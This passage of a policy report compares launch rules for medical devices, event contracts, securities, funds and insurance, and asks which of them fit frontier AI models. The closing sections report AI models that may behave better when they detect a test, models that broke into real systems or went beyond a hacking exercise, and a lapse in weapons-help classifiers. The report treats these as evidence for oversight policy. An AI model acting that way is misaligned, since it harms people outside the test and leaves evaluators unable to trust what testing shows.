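The rules for class III are tighter. A change that affects safety or effectiveness normally needs a supplement, an application to amend the original approval. For many manufacturing changes, the company only has to send a 30-day notice, as for a moderate change to a drug. Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim (2014) found a median of 50 supplements per original approval for pacemakers, implanted defibrillators and similar heart devices. One supplement covered Sprint Fidelis, a thin defibrillator wire that Medtronic began selling in 2004 without first testing it in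 patients. About 268,000 people had received one by 2007, when Medtronic withdrew it because the wires could fracture.

Software that uses AI strains this system because its makers may want to retrain it several times a year. The FDA therefore allows predetermined change control plans, in which a company describes future updates in its original application and the FDA approves them in advance. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first plans to 2020, before Congress explicitly authorised them in December 2022.

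The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends a plan with three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them with pass marks set beforehand, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The August 2025 edition keeps this structure. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can release any update that fits the description and passes the tests. StarFish Medical, a device design firm, says the company must update the label to tell users about the changes, and that departing from the plan generally requires a new application.

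One of the FDA's examples is software that watches patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. Suppose the software catches 95% of these episodes and gives ten false alarms a day on a typical ward (these numbers are invented). The plan lets the company retrain the software on new hospital data to reduce false alarms, if it still catches at least 95% of episodes in a test on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data.

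In March a retrained version catches 96% and gives six false alarms a day. The plan covers this update, so the company documents the test, revises the label and installs the new version without asking the FDA. If the new version had caught only 93%, the company would have had to keep the old one. In September another version also turns out to predict episodes 15 minutes before they start. Doctors might well want this, but the plan covered only detection. A warning about a patient who still looks stable could lead to unnecessary treatment, and nobody has tested for that. The company must file a new application before offering the feature, even if the software passes every test in the plan.

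The plan gives the company launch authority over a limited set of updates, while the FDA keeps it over the rest. This depends on honest testing, because the FDA may not see the March results until it inspects the company. As a partial safeguard, the law lets the FDA require the company to notify it if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan. A competitor who uses the device as a predicate must also compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not a later one, which stops unreviewed changes from becoming the new standard. Other countries may copy the idea. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for such plans.

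### When the model underneath belongs to another company

A change control plan depends on the device's maker controlling the updates. If a company builds a diagnosis assistant on Tarn, the frontier model from the first section, and Northmoor then updates Tarn, the assistant may give different answers even though its maker has changed nothing.

The FDA raised this problem in August 2026 in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that does not set policy. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the options for controlling changes, ranging from a note in the maker's own quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. Requiring prior authorisation would be hard if Northmoor replaced the old Tarn without warning. The FDA asked how contracts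 and technical controls could help makers detect and respond to such updates. It also suggested that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models for device makers to cite in applications. But as Covington notes, the device maker must evaluate the finished device rather than the underlying model. The FDA could refuse to authorise the assistant, but that would not stop Northmoor from launching Tarn.

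Another question in the discussion paper is whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. In *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), a regulatory consultant points out that the FDA has offered this trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Comments on the discussion paper closed in October. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that draft guidance on generative AI is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began that month.

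### Private certifiers in the European Union

Most medical devices go on sale in the EU without approval from a government agency. The makers of most class I devices, the lowest-risk class, declare for themselves that their products comply with the law. For higher-risk classes, the maker chooses and pays a notified body, an organisation, usually private, that a national authority has designated to check devices and their makers. The maker can't sell the device without the notified body's certificate. The United States also accredits private reviewers for some 510(k) submissions, but the FDA makes the final decision.

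EU law also assigns duties to someone inside the company. Article 15 of Regulation 2017/745 requires each maker to have at least one person responsible for regulatory compliance, with either a relevant degree and a year of experience or four years of experience. Small firms can use an outsider. This person must ensure that the company properly checks devices before release, keeps its technical documents current and reports incidents. The company may not penalise them for doing the job properly. EU drug law requires a Qualified Person to sign before a medicine leaves the factory, but Article 15 sets no such requirement for devices, so a compliance officer who objects to a shipment has no clear veto.

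### What the PIP scandal showed about private certification

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to about 300,000 women in some 65 countries. For years it filled most of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its documents. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the company's quality system since 1997. It announced each of its eight factory visits over about ten years, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors came. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures, and PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later went to prison.

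TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too, and that its job was to check the quality system and design documents, not the implants. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. Schmitt lost her case in Germany. But in 2020 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in a health insurer's case that notified bodies can in principle owe damages to patients.

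French courts were harder on TÜV Rheinland. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found it negligent. A simple comparison of purchases with production could have exposed the fraud, since PIP was buying far too little medical gel for the number of implants it made.

The PIP case is weak evidence that charging manufacturers a fee makes certifiers lenient. A certifier that annoys its customer may lose the contract, but the rules at the time allowed announced visits and paper checks, so a salaried official following them could also have missed the fraud. However, an FDA investigator who visited PIP's factory in 2000 to inspect its saltwater implants found at least 11 violations of manufacturing rules. A test in 2012 is more direct evidence about the fee. Reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant with the same flaws as the ASR and found a notified body willing to certify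 it. Paying customers could look for the most lenient certifier, and AI developers could do the same if they were allowed to choose among independent verification organizations.

The reforms dealt with both weaknesses. Regulation 2017/745, which has applied since 2021, requires a surprise audit at least once every five years. For the riskiest devices, the notified body must also check, where appropriate, that the amount of material bought matches the number of devices made, a check that could have caught PIP. A lead auditor may not audit the same company for more than three years in a row. Makers can't apply to two notified bodies at once and must disclose earlier refusals. Experts from other countries help to vet each notified body before its designation. The maker still chooses and pays the notified body.

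The stricter checks took longer, and too few notified bodies qualified under the new rules to recertify every old device in time. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. Many devices stayed on sale under certificates from the old system because withdrawing them would have left hospitals short of devices. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the rules.

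### What makers must report after launch

In the United States, the maker of a medical device must tell the FDA within 30 calendar days of learning that the device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that hurt nobody but would probably cause death or serious injury if it happened again, so the FDA can learn of some dangers before anyone is harmed. The deadline shortens to five working days if the maker must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Hospitals must separately report deaths, which gives the FDA a source that the maker doesn't control.

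Most recalls are voluntary. A company that recalls or repairs devices to reduce a health risk must tell the FDA within ten working days of starting. If a device will probably cause serious harm or death and the company does nothing, the FDA can order the company to stop distributing it and then, after offering a hearing, order a recall. In the EU, companies must report a serious threat to public health within two days, a death within ten and most other serious incidents within 15. They must normally report a recall before they begin it.

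All these deadlines start when the maker judges that an event is reportable. Philips sold millions of breathing machines containing foam that could break down into particles, which patients could inhale. Between 2011 and April 2021, it sent the FDA only 30 reports connected with the foam. It announced a recall that June, and by September 2023 the FDA had received more than 116,000 reports, including 561 reports of deaths. A report doesn't prove that the foam caused the harm, and publicity brings in more reports. But Philips had received many complaints about the foam before 2021 that the FDA had not seen and so could not act on.

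## When may a new financial product launch without permission?

US financial law often lets the seller of a new product decide when to launch it. A futures exchange can open trading in a new contract one business day after filing with its regulator, and a company can register shares and sell them 20 days later even if no official has read the filing. Financial harm is usually easier to undo than a death or an injury, because a seller can sometimes cancel the product and refund the buyers.

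The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures and similar contracts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees shares, bonds and most investment funds, and the states oversee insurance. This table lists their launch rules roughly from lightest to strictest.

| Rule | Who decides | What silence means | What the reviewer judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification of futures | The exchange | Trading starts | Compliance with the law and, for a few event contracts, the public interest |
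| Registration of securities | The company, though the SEC can delay or stop the sale | The sale may start after 20 days, unless the company has waived this right | Disclosure only |
| Exchange rule filings | The SEC | The rule counts as approved after the final deadline, up to 240 days | Whether the rule fits the securities laws, including those against manipulation |
| Insurance filings | The insurer or a state official, depending on the state and product | The insurer may go ahead, or must wait | Whether the price is fair and adequate, and whether the policy's wording is lawful |

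### How an exchange certifies its own contract

Farmers and airlines use futures contracts to fix a price in advance, and speculators use them to bet on prices. Until 2000, an exchange needed approval from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) before listing each new contract. It had to show that the contract was not contrary to the public interest, which the agency interpreted to require, among other things, an economic purpose. CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a proposed rule, notes that the agency never used the economic test to prohibit a contract. The test may still have had an effect, since exchanges may have held back contracts they expected to fail it.

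Congress replaced this system with self-certification in 2000. eCFR's *Listing products for trading by certification*, the current rule, requires an exchange's filing to reach the CFTC by the start of the business day before trading begins. The exchange certifies that the contract complies with the law, explains why, and posts a copy of the filing on its website. It can ask for approval instead, but exchanges typically certify, according to the CFTC's *Provisions Common to Registered Entities* (2024).

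The CFTC's commissioners can suspend a listing only while they pursue either a false-certification case or a petition to change the contract's terms. They have no general veto over contracts they think unwise. But the exchange must continue to police its market and list only contracts that traders can't easily manipulate, and the CFTC can take it to court if it fails to do so.

On 1 December 2017 two Chicago exchanges, CME and Cboe, certified the first US bitcoin futures. Legally they could have started trading the next business day, but they had spent months talking to CFTC staff, and they agreed to share information with bitcoin trading platforms and to demand unusually large deposits from traders. CME's initial deposit was 47% of a contract's value. The CFTC had little formal power to require these measures, but it would supervise both exchanges for years.

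The Futures Industry Association complained that nobody had properly consulted the clearing firms, which guarantee their customers' trades and would have had to cover the losses if traders defaulted. These firms had no formal say in the launch. Bitcoin peaked near $20,000 on the day CME's contract opened and lost more than 80% of its value within a year, but neither exchange's clearing house failed. The large deposits probably helped, though the market was also too small to threaten a clearing house.

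### Election and sports contracts

An event contract pays a fixed sum if something happens, such as a party winning the Senate, and nothing if it doesn't. In 2010 Congress let the CFTC prohibit event contracts that involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming if it finds them contrary to the public interest. The agency's 2011 rule, listed in eCFR as *Review of event contracts based upon certain excluded commodities*, went further by stating that exchanges "shall not" list such contracts. It also set up a 90-day review, during which the CFTC must ask the exchange to suspend trading, although no statute obliges the exchange to agree.

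In the first 15 years it had this power, the CFTC used it to prohibit contracts only twice, both times contracts on elections. It blocked contracts from the exchange Nadex in 2012. In 2021 another exchange, ErisX, withdrew its contracts on American football the day before the review ended, and a commissioner later revealed that staff had drafted an order against them.

In June 2023 Kalshi, an exchange for event contracts, certified contracts on which party would control Congress. The CFTC prohibited them that September, arguing that they amounted to gambling and could give people a reason to spread false information about candidates. Kalshi sued. In September 2024 a federal judge, Jia Cobb, ruled that the contracts involved neither gaming nor unlawful activity, so the court did not consider the public interest. Trading opened that October, about 16 months after the certification. Kalshi faced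 this long delay despite the light launch rule because it had agreed to wait for the review.

The CFTC dropped its appeal in May 2025, after a change of administration. By then exchanges were listing contracts on sports, which the 2011 rule appears to forbid. The American Prospect (2026) accuses the agency of ceasing to enforce a ban it had not repealed, and the law professor Ilya Beylin makes a similar charge in DeFi Rate's *CFTC’s Prediction Markets Rule Draws Scrutiny Over Public Interest Gaps*. The CFTC answers that Congress said it "may" prohibit these contracts, which requires it to judge each one. That is a fair reading of the statute, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2011 rule, which says exchanges "shall not" list such contracts.

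Exchanges listed about five event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020, 131 in 2021 and about 1,600 in 2025, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don't Predict and Those Who Do*. Gayed's *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (2026) cites CFTC figures showing that sports contracts alone reached about $6 billion in volume in December 2025, across 1.55 million customer accounts.

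On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a rule that drops the flat ban. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) sets out the timetable. The agency must begin any review within ten days of listing and send the exchange its concerns by day 15 of the review. The exchange can answer by day 30 and propose changes, staff can recommend a decision by day 60, and the commissioners can prohibit the contract by day 90. If they issue no order, the contract may stay on sale. The agency expects to prohibit nearly all contracts that pay out directly on terrorism, assassination or war. The 2011 text still applies until the rule takes effect, 60 days after its official publication.

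The ten-day limit is demanding because exchanges list about 44 event contracts every ten days at the 2025 rate, and the June proposal let only the commissioners decide whether to open a review. When Michael Selig became chairman in December 2025, four of the five commissioners' seats were empty. Before the rule was final, Shaw (2026) objected in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets* that the proposal treated a failure to review a contract as approval, which could hamper a later commission with different views. The CFTC defends the default on the grounds that exchanges and traders need regulatory certainty. That is a reasonable aim, but ten days is very little time to notice a harm that appears only once people start trading.

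The CFTC concedes that the public may trade some harmful contracts while the agency reviews them. If it then prohibits one, it expects the exchange to cancel the contract and refund the price and fees. Traders would lose any gains they had not yet collected.

The CFTC has also tried to keep other regulators out. It has sued six states that treat these markets as gambling, according to the magazine Social Policy. Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* reports that in October 2026 the agency proposed to write its exclusive authority into its rules. If it succeeds, the states will be unable to block contracts that the CFTC chooses not to review.

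The CFTC has been stricter about what exchanges tell it and how they market their products. In September it warned exchanges to address the risk of manipulation before listing bets on whether someone will say a certain word, according to Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*. In November it was examining whether Kalshi had properly notified it of some contracts, EconoTimes reported. Gayed describes a 3 December proposal to restrict advertising, "risk-free" bonuses and payment by credit card.

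### Selling shares while the regulator is shut

A company's registration statement describes its business and risks. Under section 8(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, the statement takes effect 20 days after filing. The SEC can refuse to let it take effect if it is plainly incomplete or inaccurate, and can issue a stop order if it is misleading about something important. The SEC can't refuse on the grounds that the company looks like a bad investment, and the law forbids sellers to tell investors that the SEC has approved the shares' merits.

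State regulators sometimes did judge the merit of an offering. In 1980 Massachusetts barred its residents from buying shares in Apple's first public offering because it thought the price was too high for the company's earnings. In 1996 Congress ended most state review of shares listed on the main exchanges.

Almost every company that goes public gives up the 20-day right. Its registration includes a "delaying amendment", a sentence that postpones the sale until the SEC declares the registration effective. Without it, the company would normally have to set its share price 20 days ahead, and any correction could restart the wait. Underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, also want the SEC's questions answered first, because investors can sue them if the document is misleading. So a law that requires notice and a waiting period works in practice as prior approval of the disclosure. The same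 could happen with the notice periods that legislators have proposed for AI models, if developers decided that launching before they had answered a regulator's questions was too risky.

The federal government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025, and the SEC sent home more than 90% of its staff, leaving nobody to declare registrations effective. On 9 October the remaining staff said they would not object if companies using the 20-day rule left the price out of their registrations until the sale. MapLight Therapeutics, a drug developer, went public this way in late October and raised about $250 million. Navan, a business travel company, raised about $923 million a few days later, and its shares fell 20% on their first day.

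A fall in price doesn't show that the disclosure was poor. The shutdown is also a weak test of launching without review, because Navan had submitted drafts months earlier and SEC staff had probably already commented on them. The companies also remained liable under section 11 of the same law, which lets investors who lose money because of a false registration statement sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them.

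### How a new fund gets onto a stock exchange

A stock exchange that wants to change its rules, for example to list a new type of fund, must file the change with the SEC. The SEC has 45 days from publication to decide, though extensions and formal proceedings can lengthen this to 240 days. If the SEC misses the final deadline, the change counts as approved. The SEC must approve the change if the exchange shows that it is consistent with the securities laws, which require exchange rules to guard against fraud and manipulation. This test is stricter than the one for shares, but the SEC still doesn't judge whether the fund is a good investment.

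For years the SEC rejected funds that would hold bitcoin, mainly because it feared manipulation of the bitcoin market. But it allowed funds that held bitcoin futures, and in August 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that the SEC had not justified treating the two differently. In January 2024 the SEC approved the first funds that would hold bitcoin itself, reasoning that bitcoin's price moved closely with the price of CME's futures, so CME's surveillance would help to detect manipulation. The SEC's approval, under a stricter rule, therefore relied on a contract that CME had certified for itself in 2017.

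In September 2025 the SEC applied this reasoning more generally by approving standards for listing commodity funds. An exchange can now list such a fund without a separate filing if, for instance, futures on the commodity have traded for at least six months on a regulated market that shares surveillance information. The exchange only has to disclose the listing within five business days after trading starts. SEC commissioner Caroline Crenshaw objected that the agency was avoiding its duty to examine unproven products one by one.

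Bitwise soon used the new standards and the 20-day rule together. On 28 October 2025, during the shutdown, it launched a fund holding the cryptocurrency Solana. CME had offered Solana futures since March, the fund met the general standards, and its registration took effect automatically under the 20-day rule. No official at either agency had to approve the fund. Each shortcut is defensible alone, but the standards treat six months of futures trading as a sign that someone has checked the market, and that trading may have begun on only the exchange's own assurance that the futures complied with the rules.

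### Insurance prices that need a state's approval

US states regulate insurance prices and policy wording through three main systems. Under use-and-file, an insurer can start charging a new price and then file it within a set time, often 15 or 30 days. Under file-and-use, it must file first but doesn't need a reply. Under prior approval, it must wait for the state insurance commissioner to approve the price, although in many states a price counts as approved if the commissioner misses a deadline. A state may apply different systems to car insurance and to policies for large businesses.

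The commissioner judges prices as well as disclosure. State laws generally forbid prices that are excessive, unfairly discriminatory or too low to pay future claims. Customers can't easily tell when a price is too low, because the policy just seems like a good deal until the insurer runs out of money.

California has required prior approval of car and home insurance prices since voters passed Proposition 103 in 1988. State Farm, the state's largest home insurer, stopped accepting new home customers there in May 2023, citing construction costs, wildfire risk and the price of its own insurance. Insurers also blamed slow approvals. These causes are hard to separate, but a regulator who can reject a price increase can't make an insurer keep selling at the old price.

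### Who can stop a product inside the firm?

Banks can introduce many new products without asking a regulator, so their supervisors look at how each bank makes the decision. OCC Bulletin 2017-43, from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, tells banks to assess the risks and get internal approval before a launch. Managers should consult departments such as compliance, legal and technology, and set limits and an exit plan in case the product goes wrong. They should also discuss big departures from the bank's existing plans with the OCC beforehand.

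The bulletin is guidance and does not give compliance officers a legal veto. Its force comes from examiners, who can criticise a bank that ignores it. In 2025 the OCC removed damage to a bank's reputation from the risks its examiners assess, but it left the guidance on new products in place. That October it proposed to reserve formal criticism mainly for practices that threaten material financial harm, which would make it harder for examiners to fault a careless approval process before it causes losses.

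EU law makes similar steps mandatory. Under MiFID II, a directive on investment services that has applied since January 2018, a firm that creates an investment product must run an approval process before selling it. The firm must decide which customers the product suits and which it doesn't, test how it would perform in bad conditions, and review it after launch. The board must have effective control of the process, and compliance staff must monitor it. These duties remain in force, although a 2021 amendment exempted some simple bonds. In December 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to add tests of whether products offer value for money.

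The United Kingdom also holds individual managers accountable. Under rules that took effect for banks in 2016 and later for most other financial firms, regulators must approve senior managers before they take their posts, and each manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can punish a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament first planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but moved the burden of proof to the regulators before the rules took effect.

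TSB, a British bank, shows how this applies to a launch. In April 2018 it moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed at once and locked many of them out of their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, its former chief information officer, £81,620, because he had relied too heavily on the supplier's own assurances and had not made sure it was ready to run the system. His fine meant that a senior manager could not simply blame a contractor. Such cases have been rare, so it is hard to tell how much the rule changes decisions. In July 2025 the government proposed to cut the regime's paperwork and the number of posts that need approval in advance, while keeping senior managers personally accountable.

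### Banning a product after launch

Where nobody approves products in advance, a regulator may need the power to ban them later. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and national regulators have had this power under EU law since January 2018. ESMA can ban a product only if it raises a significant concern about investor protection or threatens markets, existing EU rules don't deal with the problem, and national regulators haven't dealt with it adequately.

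ESMA used it that year against binary options, which pay a fixed sum or nothing, often depending on whether a price rises or falls within minutes. The seller usually took the other side of the bet, so it gained when its customers lost. ESMA banned sales to retail clients, meaning ordinary members of the public, for three months from 2 July 2018. It renewed the ban three times, for three months each, and let it lapse in July 2019, after most national regulators had adopted permanent bans. The United Kingdom made its own ban permanent in April 2019.

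Cyprus began licensing binary options firms in 2012, and its licences let them sell across the EU, so the public was exposed for about six years before the ban. The ban applied only to future sales and didn't return past losses. Some customers could still reach firms outside the EU.

US event contracts have the same payoff, and the CFTC notes that people sometimes call them binary options. But on an exchange such as Kalshi, traders bet against each other at prices they set themselves. This removes part of the conflict of interest that worried ESMA, but not the risk that many small traders lose to better-informed ones.

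### Do light launch rules let harmful products through?

The rules for launching financial products let through some that are bad for buyers. Before banning binary options in 2021, Australia's financial regulator found that about 80% of retail clients lost money on them. Célérier and Vallée (2017) examined about 55,000 structured products (investments with returns set by a formula) that European banks had sold to households. The more complex ones gave the banks higher hidden profit margins and performed worse. Ben-David and colleagues (2023) found that US exchange-traded funds specialising in fashionable themes lost about 30%, adjusted for risk, over their first five years because they tended to launch when the theme's shares were already overpriced.

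None of these studies shows that prior approval would have done better. An SEC reviewer who checked only disclosure could not have refused a fund for being fashionable, and one who judged merit might have been as wrong as Massachusetts was about Apple. Carol Simon (1989) compared new share issues from before and after the 1933 law. Before the law, investors overpaid for shares in new companies outside the New York Stock Exchange. Afterwards they no longer did, while average returns on new issues on the Exchange hardly changed. Compulsory disclosure therefore seems to have helped most where investors had the least information, though the Depression and other reforms make the two periods hard to compare.

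Insurance allows a more direct comparison, because states apply different rules to the same product in the same years. Scott Harrington (2002) found that prior approval made little lasting difference to average car insurance prices relative to claims. It was associated with less stable results and more drivers in the last-resort pools for people whom insurers turn away. But these findings concern price regulation, and provide little evidence about whether a reviewer would catch a dangerous new product.

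The evidence is thinnest for self-certified event contracts. Bloomberg Government's *CFTC Jockeys With Congress, States for Prediction Market Primacy* (2026) reports that wagers on military action in Venezuela and Iran had helped prompt more than a dozen bills by March 2026, but the number of bills shows lawmakers' alarm, not how much harm the wagers caused. The CFTC's two prohibitions don't measure harm either, because the agency stopped looking for harmful contracts just as the market grew.

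## Which features of these regimes fit AI models?

The table compares the three regimes on the questions that matter most for a launch. It gives US rules except where it mentions the EU.

| | Drugs | Medical devices | Financial products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who says yes? | A senior FDA official; in the EU, the European Commission | The FDA for most devices of moderate or high risk; the maker for most class I devices; in the EU, a notified body for higher-risk devices | Usually the seller or the exchange; a regulator for exchange rules and some insurance prices |
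| What does silence mean? | No sale, though a first human trial may start after 30 days | No sale, unless the type of device is exempt | Usually the product goes on sale, at once or after a deadline |
| Who inside the firm must sign? | The quality control unit, for each batch; in the EU, a Qualified Person | In the EU, a compliance officer oversees checks but has no clear veto | In the EU, the board must control the approval process for investment products; US banks have only guidance |
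| Who can override the decision? | The FDA Commissioner or the Health Secretary; a court can reverse a refusal | More senior FDA officials, up to the Commissioner | The CFTC can prohibit some event contracts; the SEC can stop a misleading share sale |
| What must the firm report after launch? | Serious, unexpected reactions within 15 days | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions within 30 days | No single rule; exchanges must police their markets |

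The rules for drugs and high-risk devices combine compulsory testing with a veto. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this combination approval regulation and argue that each half strengthens the other. A company runs the tests that the FDA wants because it can't sell the drug without them, and the FDA can then base its decision on the results. (Carpenter also led the studies of FDA deadlines.) But the system works only if the regulator can define the product, measure its risks and find out whether the company really tested it.

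### Nobody agrees how to measure the danger

A drug reviewer knows roughly which harms to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, so researchers have spent decades measuring how often this happens and how severe it is. Carpenter and Ezell warn that a regulator of frontier models may be able to list the possible disasters without knowing how likely they are, or may not even be able to list them.

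Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Developers publish scores on tests of whether a model behaves as intended, but training may only have taught the model to do well on those tests.

In the summer of 2026, the US government held back models from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. OpenAI's proposal for regulating frontier models has a similar gap. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), it specifies how federal rules would displace state laws much more fully than it does measurement methods and thresholds.

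Some dangers are easier to measure than others. A tester can count how many practice networks a model breaks into, but has no past cases to count when estimating the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe.

Benefit is also hard to define. The FDA weighs a drug's harm against the effect claimed on its label, but a general-purpose model has no such label. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, avoids this problem in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* by proposing that reviewers test only for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. US drug law also required proof only of safety until 1962. Testing only for safety is more reasonable for models than it was for drugs, since customers can usually tell whether a model is useful to them. But a reviewer who measures only danger has no estimate of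 the benefits lost when a model is refused, which would strengthen the bias towards caution that critics see in the FDA.

### What tests before a launch can predict

Testing a model can be less informative than a drug trial, partly because a model, unlike a pill, can sometimes detect that it is being tested and may behave better as a result. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists this among the limits of its analysis and adds that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. Testers also tend to look for failures they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare them to bank supervisors, who ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis but never tested for a large enough fall in house prices.

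In METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's claim that there was a low risk, as of July, of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that the developer did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

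The review was fairly light. The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so a fuller investigation might have found better or worse evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

A regulator with these findings would be like someone who thinks a drug is harmless because the dose is tiny. The findings might justify approving the models of July 2026, but they wouldn't help with a stronger model. For that, the regulator would need the evidence about safeguards and training that Jurkovic and colleagues found lacking.

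Measuring capability is getting harder too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security researcher's blog ai.rud.is, says that models now score too near the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research for the tests to tell them apart. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A rule that applies only above a threshold is hard to enforce if the developer and its reviewer can't agree whether a model has reached it.

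### Changing a model and taking it back

The FDA approves a drug with a fixed formula, but a developer, and often its customers, can change an AI model by training it further or connecting it to new tools. Carpenter and Ezell point out that it is then unclear when the result counts as a new model. These changes also make evidence harder to pool, because incident reports about slightly different versions may not describe the same risk.

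The safeguards around a model can change even if the model doesn't. Cato notes that Anthropic's Claude Fable, one of the models held back in 2026, returned with new guardrails that limit what it can do and pass more requests to weaker models. A reviewer would therefore have to approve the model and its safeguards together, and someone would have to check that the safeguards kept working. In August Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers (automatic filters) meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier.

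This is similar to a factory making a faulty batch of an approved drug. US law requires drug makers to have a quality control unit, and a similar unit would fit this problem well, since it could check the running system against a written specification. The change control plans that the FDA accepts for AI-enabled devices would suit routine updates. For instance, Northmoor could retrain Tarn without asking as long as the model stayed below an agreed score on hacking tests, although the plan's reliability would depend on the quality of those tests.

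Withdrawal works for a model on the developer's own servers, as Fable's weeks offline showed, but not for open weights. An unreleased model can also be dangerous. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a failed drug sits on the shelf and harms nobody, whereas someone could steal a model's weights before launch. Rules for AI therefore need to cover security during development, which matters much less for drugs.

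### Who gets hurt

A patient takes a drug for their own benefit, usually on a doctor's advice. Most of the people Tarn might harm would never have chosen to use it, so neither consent nor a doctor's judgement would protect them. Refunds can undo some financial harm, but they would not help a hospital whose network had gone down.

A model can harm people outside the developer even during testing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network with internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The exercise ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally released models, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. But testers often have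 to remove safeguards to see what a model can do.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude broke into real systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

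Because of these incidents, two features of drug law would need to change if applied to AI models. A first human trial may start by default after 30 days, but its participants have normally agreed to take part. People whose systems a model might attack have not, so a regulator should probably require proof of containment before the most dangerous tests begin. The 15-day period for reporting serious reactions starts only when the company learns of them. Anthropic could have met that deadline in the January case and still reported the incident seven months late, so a reporting rule for AI would also have to require companies to look for incidents.

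### Whether a reviewer can keep up

Carpenter and Ezell count more than 60,000 bank examiners in US government agencies in 2022, and big banks send regulators hundreds or thousands of figures every quarter. Nobody oversees AI developers this closely, but Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, reports that in October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has.

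METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared the following month, drew on extensive confidential data. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. Researchers at both organisations were also very uncertain how to interpret the evidence, so METR's difficulty was not mainly a lack of expertise.

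A private review can inform the reviewer without informing anyone else. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can tell which evaluators are competent and companies find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. Europe's system of notified bodies was vulnerable to such hiring. A regulator with legal powers could demand the data without an invitation, but it would also have to balance openness against protecting trade secrets.

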